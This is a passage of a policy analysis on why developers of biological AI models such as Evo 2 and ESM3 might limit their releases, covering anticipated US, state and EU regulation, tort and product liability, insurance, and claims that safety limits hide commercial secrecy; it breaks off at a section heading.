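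Neither letter says much about biological AI models in particular. "Pacing the Frontier" does not mention biology, and some of Google's signatories may work on biological models, but the list doesn't show whether they do. Conditions are also different at universities, which produce most of these models. A doctoral student who objects to a release may need the resulting paper and the supervisor's reference to find work. But a university team may have only one or two people who can train the model, so a single refusal could stop the project.

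A biosecurity adviser might change a release without any public dispute. The nearest documented case is Tina Hernandez-Boussard, who worked on the ethics and safety of both Evo models. She also co-authored the Evo 2 paper, so she could have refused to put her name to a release she thought unsafe. But Arc Institute doesn't say whether she objected to anything or what it would have released without her advice, so her influence can't be separated from what the developers already intended to do.

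## Expected regulation and shifting US federal signals

Unlike an investor or employee, who can put pressure on one developer, a government can bind every developer in its jurisdiction. Developers may therefore change what they do because they expect a law, even before anyone has drafted it. A developer that limits its model early may persuade legislators that no law is needed, or influence the one they write.

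If developers restrain themselves for this reason, their limits should tighten when regulation looks likely and loosen when it doesn't. We can check this against US federal policy, which changed direction sharply. In October 2023, President Biden ordered reporting requirements that covered large biological AI models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by autumn 2026 his administration was paying attention to AI and biological weapons again.

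### Why a developer might act before a law exists

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out a theory of how companies can prevent regulation by cutting pollution voluntarily. Organising and lobbying for a law takes time and money. If companies clean up enough by themselves, the further improvement from a law is no longer worth the effort and expense. Companies need to cut pollution only enough to deter the campaign, which is usually less than the law would have required.

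A simple comparison of costs shows when this would make sense for a developer of biological AI models. Suppose that a limit costs the developer C. Without the limit, legislators pass a rule with probability p₀, and complying with it costs R₀. With the limit, the probability is p₁ and the cost of complying is R₁, which may be lower because the developer has already done some of the work. The limit pays for itself if

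C < p₀R₀ − p₁R₁

For example, a limit might cost a developer $1 million and halve the chance of a rule that would cost it $10 million. If that chance was 30%, the limit saves an expected $1.5 million and is worth adopting. If an election cuts the chance to 10%, the limit saves an expected $500,000, and a developer that cares only about these costs will drop it. It will also drop the limit if the chance stays at 30% but the rule would be milder and cost only $3 million, because the expected saving is then $450,000.

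Heading off a law benefits the whole field, but a small university group can hardly change the probability of one by itself. Its only private gain from restraint is a head start on compliance, which depends on guessing correctly what the law will require. A well-known developer has more to gain because legislators may judge the field by its conduct. The theory therefore predicts restraint among a few prominent groups. Epoch AI's database roughly fits this prediction, but concern for reputation would produce the same pattern.

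Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases more when the threat was greater. This is evidence for the theory, but the measure is imprecise, because people who join conservation groups can also boycott a company or embarrass it. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, discusses a different explanation, that pollution is often a sign of inefficient production, so cutting it saves money. Similarly, if a limit on a biological AI model costs its developer almost nothing, little or no threat of regulation is needed to explain it.

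Even when the theory is right, the resulting limits may be too weak. The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* identifies conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. Those conditions are harder to meet for pandemics than for local pollution. A pandemic would harm people worldwide, most of whom have no say in American law, and a developer can satisfy Congress without protecting them.

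### Federal signals before the revocation

Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the first federal measure to single out large biological AI models. It directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

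The order required companies to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour, including any tests of whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop biological weapons. But the order did not require companies to leave out data, withhold weights or vet users. A company could have trained a model on human viruses and published it, as long as it reported what it was doing.

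The lower threshold covered few models at first. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the threshold by a factor of six, and that more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it. xTrimoPGLM's developers were in China, where an American reporting rule would be hard to enforce. American models trained with more compute soon followed. EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of ESM3 with about 10²⁴ operations, and Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* puts Evo 2 at 2.25 × 10²⁴, more than twenty times the threshold.

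The Department of Commerce was slow to apply the order to biology. In January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed permanent quarterly reporting, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) left biological models to "a separate survey", of which there seems to be no public record. But the proposal defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres, so a non-profit such as Arc Institute could not have assumed it was exempt.

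The proposed reporting would also have taken companies little time. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. A company has little reason to weaken an expensive model to avoid so small a burden. If the order did influence developers, it more plausibly did so because they feared it was a first step towards stricter rules.

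The next signal, in October 2024, made stricter rules easier to imagine. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI, published a request for information, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). It invited developers and others to describe how they assessed dangerous capabilities and prevented misuse, but did not require them to reply or change anything. The possible precautions it listed included managing training data, securing model weights, offering models through programming interfaces, and filtering outputs.

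Developers could see from this what a future rule might contain. In its reply, Rosetta Commons (2025) listed measures that others had proposed, including monitoring models above a computing threshold, restricting training data and limiting access. The Institute's request also cited the protein designers' voluntary commitments, which more than a hundred people had signed, as evidence that the scientific community had "taken steps" to address the risks. Developers have a reason to volunteer if a regulator gives them credit for it, but this doesn't show that the signatories had that reason in mind.

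### Federal policy since January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement. The proposed rule on quarterly reporting had not taken effect. Developers of biological AI models now faced almost no immediate threat of federal regulation.

Some federal concern about biological data continued under Trump. Four days before he took office, the Department of Commerce restricted exports of certain laboratory instruments that quickly generate large biological datasets. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks* explains that officials worried rival countries could combine such data with AI and biological design tools for military purposes. The new administration sent a final version of the rule for White House review in September 2025, according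 to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Lab Equipment Final Rule to OMB* (2025). But the rule covers instruments, so a developer gains nothing under it by limiting its own model.

Trump's biosecurity order, Executive Order 14292 of May 2025, dealt mainly with laboratory research. It restricted federal funding for dangerous experiments on pathogens and directed officials to revise the screening rules for synthetic DNA. It placed no duty on developers of biological AI models. If anything, it signaled that the administration saw more danger in laboratories and the supply of DNA than in software.

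The AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused more on AI models but still relied on cooperation. It assigned the AI Safety Institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks, including biological ones. It also encouraged developers to release models openly. The Johns Hopkins guide to the plan advised CAISI to decide which outcomes would be worst, then identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and only then design tests. It warned that less selective testing could draw attention to lesser risks, and that frontier companies were already largely testing this way, at considerable cost. A university group with a new protein model had no obligation to have it tested.

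In November 2025 the government took on a larger role as a supplier of data and computing power. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) put the Department of Energy in charge of a single secure platform for AI in science, with biotechnology among its priorities. The department must vet outside researchers before they use the platform's data and models. This gives it influence over developers who want those resources, much as a funder has over its grantees, but not over developers who use public sequence databases and rent their own processors.

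Trump's next major order on AI safety, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, followed alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), companies may submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. Under the final text, the testing provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so any binding rule would have to come from Congress.

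The order also has little to do with biology. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that a model counts as a "covered frontier model" because of its cyber capabilities, measured against a classified benchmark. A model that could design a dangerous virus but could not hack a computer would not meet that definition. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes the order as relying on voluntary evaluation and focusing on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

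Concern about AI's biological risks grew that summer. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported in August that the administration was reviving biosecurity work after earlier cuts, because it feared that AI could enable biological attacks. RAND proposed nine measures against such attacks the same month. Steph Guerra, the lead author, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that companies already restricted access to many of their own tools and data, and that open ones, including those from universities, were more worrying. She favoured tiered access to the most sensitive datasets. A law based on this advice would affect the developers that earlier federal measures had mostly left alone.

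Congress has proposals to work from. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, includes recommendations for governing biological AI tools and an appendix on pending legislative proposals. In October 2026, Raj Panjabi argued in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards were not enough, and called for clear triggers for government action. A developer deciding in late 2026 what to put into its next model therefore has more reason to expect regulation than it had a year earlier, but still has no binding federal rule to comply with.

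On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another voluntary agreement with no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Google and NVIDIA have helped to build biological AI models, but the companies signed as leaders in general-purpose AI and computing. The universities that produce most biological models did not sign.

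Many economists treat such agreements as a cheaper substitute for regulation, which companies accept because the threat of regulation is credible. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argued that governments may instead use them as weak tools when political opposition rules out anything stronger. The accord looks closer to Lyon's description, since the administration had rejected mandatory licensing less than four months before. If so, developers can infer from the accord that binding rules are some way off, and it gives them little reason to add limits of their own.

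### State and European rules that miss most biological models

States have gone further than the federal government, but they wrote their laws for frontier laboratories. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to follow a similar approach. Illinois's SB 315 also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

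A university group or young biotechnology company will almost never have that much revenue, and its models are also too small. Training Evo 2 took less than a fortieth of the computing power at which California's law begins to apply. A large company can meet the revenue test and still have biological models that the law does not cover. Google's duties under the law, for example, concern its frontier models and would not normally extend to a specialised system such as AlphaProteo.

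Biological models could eventually reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In its study of the 2023 order, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. At that rate, a successor to Evo 2 would pass the threshold within about two years. But growth seems to have slowed, since Evo 2 used less than four times as much compute in early 2025 as xTrimoPGLM had in 2023. The laws also define a foundation model partly by its generality, and a developer could argue that a model of DNA or proteins is too specialised to qualify.

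Even state laws are uncertain. The National Law Review notes that the White House has issued executive orders intended to halt state regulation of AI. A developer deciding whether a limit is worthwhile has to consider both the chance that a state will extend its law to biological models and the chance that the federal government will block it.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering them. Its rules for general-purpose AI models use a guideline threshold of 10²³ operations, which both Evo 2 and the largest ESM3 exceed. But the guidelines have a second criterion, that the model can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law for Now* argues that the EU's AI Office could bring these models under the rules by treating protein and DNA sequences as languages. ESM3 reads and writes sequences of amino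 acids much as a chatbot reads and writes words, and NVIDIA has advertised Evo 2 in similar terms.

Broadening the definition would not achieve much by itself. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models have duties such as providing technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. They must assess and reduce serious risks only if a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Evo 2 used less than a quarter of that. The European Commission can give a smaller model the same status, so European rules could still have real consequences for biological developers, but only if the Commission decided to designate a particular model.

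### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the government's description. OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million between them, mostly in computing power, model credits, and trusted access to their most capable models. Basecamp Research, a British company that builds biological AI models, will contribute expertise and access to its models. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and hopes to offer trusted access to its specialised science models.

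The lab will not regulate anybody. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says that it will also ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's description sets out no power to inspect a model or restrict its release. The same package of measures included £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced AI models, as Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reported. (The headline gives the sums in euros by mistake.)

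The lab gives developers a reason to restrict access to their models without penalising those that release them openly. A company that controls access to its model can grant the lab special access, gain a prestigious partner and have some influence on British policy. An academic group that has published its weights has no special access to offer. Companies might also hope that such partnerships will make legislation seem less necessary, as Maxwell and colleagues would expect. Google DeepMind had launched its own biosecurity programme in July, with more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. No American or British rule on biological models required the programme, but the company may have been anticipating one.

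### Testing the theory

Evo 2 is compatible with the theory, even though Arc Institute released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked Biden's order. The model was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Training took several months, so the developers must have chosen the data in 2024, when the order was in force. Adding the viral genomes after the revocation would have required further training and new safety tests.

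The first Evo is more informative because it fell below the reporting threshold for biological models. It had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA. A standard estimate of training computation, six times the product of these numbers, gives roughly 1.3 × 10²² operations, about an eighth of the threshold. The developers still excluded the same kinds of virus. They may have expected the threshold to fall, but nothing in the order suggested that leaving out data would exempt them from reporting.

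EvolutionaryScale's choices are even harder to explain as a response to the order. The company filtered only the open version of ESM3, which had 1.4 billion parameters and was far below the reporting threshold, and not the largest version, which was above it. A company trying mainly to satisfy the reporting rule would have concentrated on the larger model. EvolutionaryScale could have expected later laws to target open models, but the order gave no particular sign of this.

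Expected regulation could still have played a smaller role in either case. Companies covered by the order had to report red-team results, and a model trained on little data about human viruses will do better in such tests. The prospect of reporting could have strengthened a decision that the developers had already made for other reasons. But Arc Institute had little to gain under the order from leaving the viruses out, and its researchers gave other reasons for doing so. On this evidence, scientific norms explain the best-known cases of data exclusion better than expected regulation does.

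Later model releases could provide a better test if researchers date each decision correctly. A developer can remove an access restriction in a day but usually settles the contents of a training set months before release. If the threat of regulation influenced developers, they should have loosened managed access soon after January 2025 and excluded data less often from models whose training began after that date. The change should have been largest among American developers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and small or absent among developers below that threshold or outside the United States. Limits should then return as legislation becomes more likely, and should resemble what the leading bills propose.

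The theory would be in doubt if developers who started training in 2025 kept their exclusions at the same rate as before, or if limits were no more common above the old threshold than just below it. Arc Institute's next genome model will be an obvious case to examine, but it would not settle the question alone, because the Institute may reuse its existing dataset to save work, as it did when it built Evo 2 on the data from the first Evo. The virus genomes that Arc Institute and Stanford University designed with the Evo models do not test the theory, because that work began with models that already had the exclusion. A new developer that assembles its data from scratch would be a better test.

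Epoch AI's database is not yet enough for this comparison. It begins less than five months before the revocation and contains very few biological models with a documented safeguard. Sorting models by release date would also put some, such as Evo 2, on the wrong side of the revocation. Developers could make the test possible by publishing when they finalized their training data and why they left anything out.

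## Legal liability for misuse by others

Developers of biological AI models have no binding federal safety rule to follow, but American courts can already make them pay for harm that their carelessness helps to cause. Tort law, which judges have developed case by case, lets injured people claim this compensation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that tort law applies to software by default, because no statute says otherwise. A developer might therefore leave viral data out of training, or vet its users, for fear that somebody will misuse the model and the victims will sue.

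Nobody appears to have sued the developer of a biological AI model over someone else's misuse of it. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan lists the first large group of American lawsuits over general-purpose AI models in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), all against companies that offer chatbots. No court had ruled on liability in those cases by December 2025, according to Bexis (2025), who blogs about product liability from the defendants' side. A court hearing a case about a biological model would have to reason from older cases on subjects such as anthrax and guns.

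### How a negligence claim would proceed

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The victim or the victim's family would have to prove that the developer owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was a factual cause of the harm, and that the connection was close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible.

Lawfare describes a company's general duty to take reasonable care towards anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have no contract with it. It is less clear when this duty covers crimes committed by strangers, and two Florida cases reached opposite conclusions.

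The nearest biological precedent is Justice Anstead's 2008 opinion for the Florida Supreme Court in *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc*. Robert Stevens died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax from a letter sent to his workplace. His widow sued the US government and Battelle, a private research institute, claiming that poor security had let somebody take the anthrax from their laboratories. The government argued that it had no duty to protect a stranger from an unknown criminal. The court held that laboratories handling such material owe the public a duty of care, and that the duty grows with the risk. It stressed that people could hardly protect themselves once the anthrax was loose.

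In the other case, Judge Polen wrote for a Florida appeals court that a wholesale gun distributor owed no duty to the widow of a teacher whom a student had shot, even if the distributor could have added safety features. The gun was not defective, and the distributor had sold it lawfully to a licensed dealer.

If someone stole the weights of a closed model, the developer would be in much the same position as the anthrax laboratories. The comparison is less clear for a developer that publishes its weights. Like the gun distributor, it has lawfully supplied something useful that works as intended, but a model that could help start a pandemic might do far more damage than a gun.

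Judges can also refuse to recognise a duty on grounds of public policy. Ramakrishnan cites a 2023 case in which California's highest court considered the consequences for the community and decided that employers owed no duty to people who caught COVID-19 from a worker in their household. A pandemic could produce millions of claimants, so a court might use similar reasoning to protect a developer.

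**Breach.** Judges and lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Jurors usually get vaguer instructions. In California, they have to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation.

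Hardly any biological models have documented safeguards, but common practice doesn't settle whether a developer is liable for omitting them. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, although few tugs carried them. Arc Institute and EvolutionaryScale left viral data out of their open models, which may have made it harder for other developers to claim that the precaution is impractical. A developer also couldn't escape liability simply by arguing that nothing would have made its model safer. Ramakrishnan observes that releasing a product can itself be careless if the remaining danger is too great.

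To prove **factual cause**, the claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened if the developer had taken the precaution it neglected. Proving that the attacker used the model would not be enough. A developer that failed to exclude viral data, for example, could argue that even if it had excluded the data, the attacker would have added it back by fine-tuning.

Open release makes liability for misuse harder to prove because the developer has no record of who used the model or for what. Ramakrishnan notes that fear of liability can therefore encourage open release, even though it is riskier. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

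Courts sometimes relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. One federal court reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In litigation over DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy, California's highest court let claimants recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. That approach would suit biological models badly. The manufacturers had sold essentially the same drug, whereas models differ in what they can do, and many are free, so there are no sales to measure.

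Liability also becomes a weaker restraint as competitors catch up, because plaintiffs must prove factual cause. Once several developers offer the same dangerous ability, each can argue that the attacker would have used another model.

**Proximate cause and the intervening crime.** A court can find that a developer's carelessness contributed to an attack but was too remote from it to justify damages. Defendants often argue that someone else's deliberate crime relieves them of responsibility. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, rejects this argument where the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The main reason to keep viral data out of a model is to prevent deliberate misuse, so an attack would be the kind of harm the precaution was meant to avoid.

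The developer could still stress that the attacker also had to obtain the DNA, turn it into a working virus and release it. Anstead left proximate cause to be decided later, noting that the laboratories could owe a duty and still win on that issue. The federal government settled with the Stevens family for $2.5 million in 2011, so no jury decided the question.

Responsibility could also shift to someone who modified the model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a medical model, which then misdiagnoses a patient. He doubts that the original developer should be liable unless it had reason to expect carelessness. Similarly, a virologist who trained Evo 2 on the excluded data and published the resulting model would be a more obvious defendant than Arc Institute. But Arc Institute had acknowledged that further training might get round the exclusion, so it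 would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable.

Some scholars would hold developers liable without proof of carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development with using dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took care. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have generally applied this rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who supply them. The rule also covers only uncommon activities, and developing models with dangerous abilities may become common.

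### Whether a model is a product

Product liability would give a victim another way to sue. Sharkey (2024) favours this approach in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* because product liability concentrates on defects in the AI system, which are often easier to examine than its developer's conduct. But the law is unsettled on whether a model is a product. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the ruling. Courts in California have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products.

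If a biological model did count as a product, the claimant would probably allege that its design was defective. Under one common test, jurors weigh the design's benefits against its risks and consider whether a safer alternative was feasible. For a protein model, the alternative might be a version trained without dangerous viral sequences. EvolutionaryScale's tests of ESM3 would help the claimant, because they suggest that filtering out such sequences need not do much harm to a model's other uses. The developer of a model for designing vaccines would have a better defence, since removing the viral data could make the model unfit for that purpose.

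A design claim would not cover every mistake. If a developer gave a dangerous model to someone it should have recognised as a threat, the fault would lie in the developer's vetting, and the victim would have to sue for negligence.

Product liability generally applies only to those who distribute products commercially, and Ramakrishnan concludes that it almost certainly doesn't cover an open release without a commercial motive. Arc Institute, a non-profit, would have a strong argument that product liability doesn't cover its release of Evo 2. NVIDIA's argument would be weaker because it distributes the model partly to support its own business. Neither would be exempt from negligence law, and a disclaimer in the model's licence could hardly bind a victim who had never agreed to it.

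### Why fear may exceed the legal risk

A developer may be unlikely to lose such a case, given the obstacles to proving causation, but it could still fear being sued. Defending a lawsuit is expensive even for the side that wins, and lawyers for the victims could demand internal messages about safety. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it might have to pay. Because of the lack of precedents, a developer's lawyers also can't promise that a judge would dismiss the claim early.

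Fear of liability can keep useful products from being sold. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their supply. A developer of biological AI models might likewise keep a model private because its lawyers overestimate the legal risk.

There is little public evidence that any developer has limited a model to avoid legal liability. Arc Institute's researchers did not mention lawsuits when they explained why they had excluded viral data. They also published their safety tests and their doubts about the exclusion, which a developer worried mainly about liability would have had reason to avoid. Legal advice is usually confidential, so liability may still have influenced decisions that developers explained in other ways.

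### When the harm is larger than the developer's assets

Liability may be too weak a deterrent even if courts always identify the right defendant. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a firm has too little reason to prevent harm when the damages would exceed its assets, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

Suppose that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected loss to society is

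$10 billion × 1/100,000 = $100,000 a year

If the developer has only $50 million in assets, it cannot pay more than that, so its own expected loss is

$50 million × 1/100,000 = $500 a year

A safeguard that costs $20,000 a year and removes the risk would save society a net $80,000 a year. But the developer would be paying $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $500, so on purely financial grounds it would not buy the safeguard unless it had assets of at least $2 billion. These figures assume that the victims always win. If they had a one in ten chance of proving their case, the developer's expected loss would fall to $50. Even a developer rich enough to pay the full $10 billion would then expect to lose only $10,000 a year, so damages alone would not persuade any developer to buy the safeguard.

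Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Suppose a $400 filter halves the risk. Under strict liability, the filter would reduce the developer's expected payment from $500 to $250, so it saves less than it costs. Under negligence, if the court accepts the filter as reasonable care, the developer avoids the whole $500 and has reason to buy it. But if the court also expects the $20,000 safeguard, the developer is better off buying neither and accepting the small chance of bankruptcy.

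Ramakrishnan uses this difference to argue that negligence is better suited to catastrophic risks, but his own example shows that the advantage is limited. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A $10 million safety programme would leave a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a $200 million programme would leave a 0.1% risk. With the cheaper programme, the developer would expect to lose $60 million, which is the $10 million cost plus a 1% chance of losing $5 billion. It would not spend $200 million to avoid that loss, even if the better programme fully protected it from liability.

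These calculations suggest that fear of damages should restrain wealthy companies much more than start-ups or small institutes, although some biosecurity experts worry more about open tools from universities. A university may have large assets, but the laboratory releasing the model may not feel the threat of damages. Many public universities also share some of their state's immunity from lawsuits.

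### Insurance

Insurance could solve part of the problem by making the developer pay for the risk in advance. Full cover in the example would cost at least $100,000 a year. An insurer that could verify the safeguard would charge far less to a developer that had it, so spending $20,000 on the safeguard would save the developer money.

The developer has little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, because only $500 of the $100,000 premium would protect its own assets. The other $99,500 would cover losses it would never have to pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers two remedies: requiring firms to buy insurance, and barring firms without enough assets from the activity. Either could improve safety, but could also exclude small developers whose work is worth the risk.

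Compulsory insurance works best when insurers can see how careful their customers are. They could check Evo 2's published training data fairly easily, but they would have to audit a closed model. If insurers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they have to charge both the same, and being insured may make developers less careful. Insurers would also have trouble setting a fair price, because no known attack has involved a biological AI model.

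Ordinary liability policies may not cover an attack. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These could apply to a model that generates DNA or protein sequences. Insurers also commonly exclude losses from communicable diseases. An exclusion should make a developer with large assets more cautious, because it has more to lose, but makes little difference to one that would go bankrupt anyway. It also leaves insurers with no reason to inspect the model.

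### What a written risk assessment can prove

If a developer assesses its model before release, both sides in a later lawsuit can use the assessment as evidence. The developer can use it to show that it consulted experts, tested the model and acted on the results. The victims can use it to show that the developer foresaw the attack. If the assessment identified a serious danger and the developer released the model unchanged, the victims could also seek punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish reckless conduct.

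In a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT, his family alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. A developer of biological AI models could face the same kind of argument after an attack. Lawyers would want to see its answers on CEPI's application form, which asks how much a proposed tool would help an expert to cause harm.

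This gives developers a reason not to investigate. Failing to test a dangerous model can itself be careless, but it leaves the claimant with less evidence to show a jury. Ramakrishnan considers this incentive a serious flaw in relying on tort law and argues for regulation that would let government or independent experts check how developers handle risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes comprehensive safety documentation for frontier AI, drawing on liability rules in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software. If developers of biological models also had to keep such records, they would no longer gain an advantage by not looking for risks.

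### Bills, safe harbours and the European directive

The main federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. senators introduced in September 2025. It would settle the argument about products by creating federal product liability for AI systems. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, a developer could be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous system, including when someone misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A victim claiming negligent design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, but the text on congress.wiki makes an exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable".

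The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to customers, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. But its main liability provisions concern harm to a "business or consumer", so lawyers might dispute whether the provisions protect a bystander who never used the model. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*.

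States have mostly responded to harm from chatbots. California now lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights. A broader California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI acted autonomously. That law would rarely help the victim of a biological attack, because the developer would blame the attacker rather than the model.

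Other proposals would reduce liability for developers that take precautions. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists these "safe harbors" among six tools a panel suggested for governing AI. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. The federal RISE Act, proposed in 2025, would protect developers from some claims when licensed professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. Neither bill was written with biological models in mind.

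The European Union has gone further than Congress. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, although the victim still has to establish that the product was defective.

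The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A non-profit that gives away a biological model will probably be exempt, while a company that builds a paid service on the same model may be liable for defects in it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to bring negligence claims over AI.

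A safe harbour for biological models could grant legal protection only to developers that exclude dangerous data or undergo an outside evaluation. Developers could then document risks with less fear that the records would be used against them, and they would have a reason to keep a limit after rivals had dropped theirs. But the protection would be worth most to companies with large assets and little to a developer that expects to pay only $500.

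## The charge that safety limits are commercial secrecy

A biological AI model that helps find new drugs can be worth a lot of money, so its developer has a reason to keep it closed whatever the biosecurity risk. Some scientists suspect that money is often the real reason, and that developers cite biosecurity because it sounds more respectable. If they are right, some apparent restraint is ordinary trade secrecy and will last only as long as secrecy is profitable.

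### The sceptics' case

This charge appears in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), a comment that people associated with Rosetta Commons sent to the US AI Safety Institute. Some scientists in that community feared that developers were using biosecurity "as a pretext" to delay or withhold a model for commercial advantage. They doubted that safety was the only reason Google DeepMind had withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of mutations. They also objected that *Nature* had published the company's paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, without the model's code or weights.

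Sceptics complain partly because secrecy hinders other scientists. Without a model's code and weights, they can't reproduce its results. Researchers have also often built new tools by altering the insides of earlier models, which they can't do through a website. Curtis and colleagues added that small academic groups may be unable to run a system for vetting users. If governments required one, some of these groups might release nothing. A company that already sells access through a hosted service could meet the same rule much more easily, so it could gain from persuading regulators that closed models are safer.

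These critics still consider biosecurity. Anthony Gitter, who helped write an open letter against the secrecy around AlphaFold 3, also worked on Protein Set Transformer, a model for studying viruses. His team calculated what share of the viruses in the model's training data infect humans and other mammals, and counted the sequences that appear on official watchlists. It also asked independent experts to consider the model's impact. The team then released the code and weights, which some companies keep private, and published its reasoning, so others could dispute it.

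### The Rosetta Commons survey

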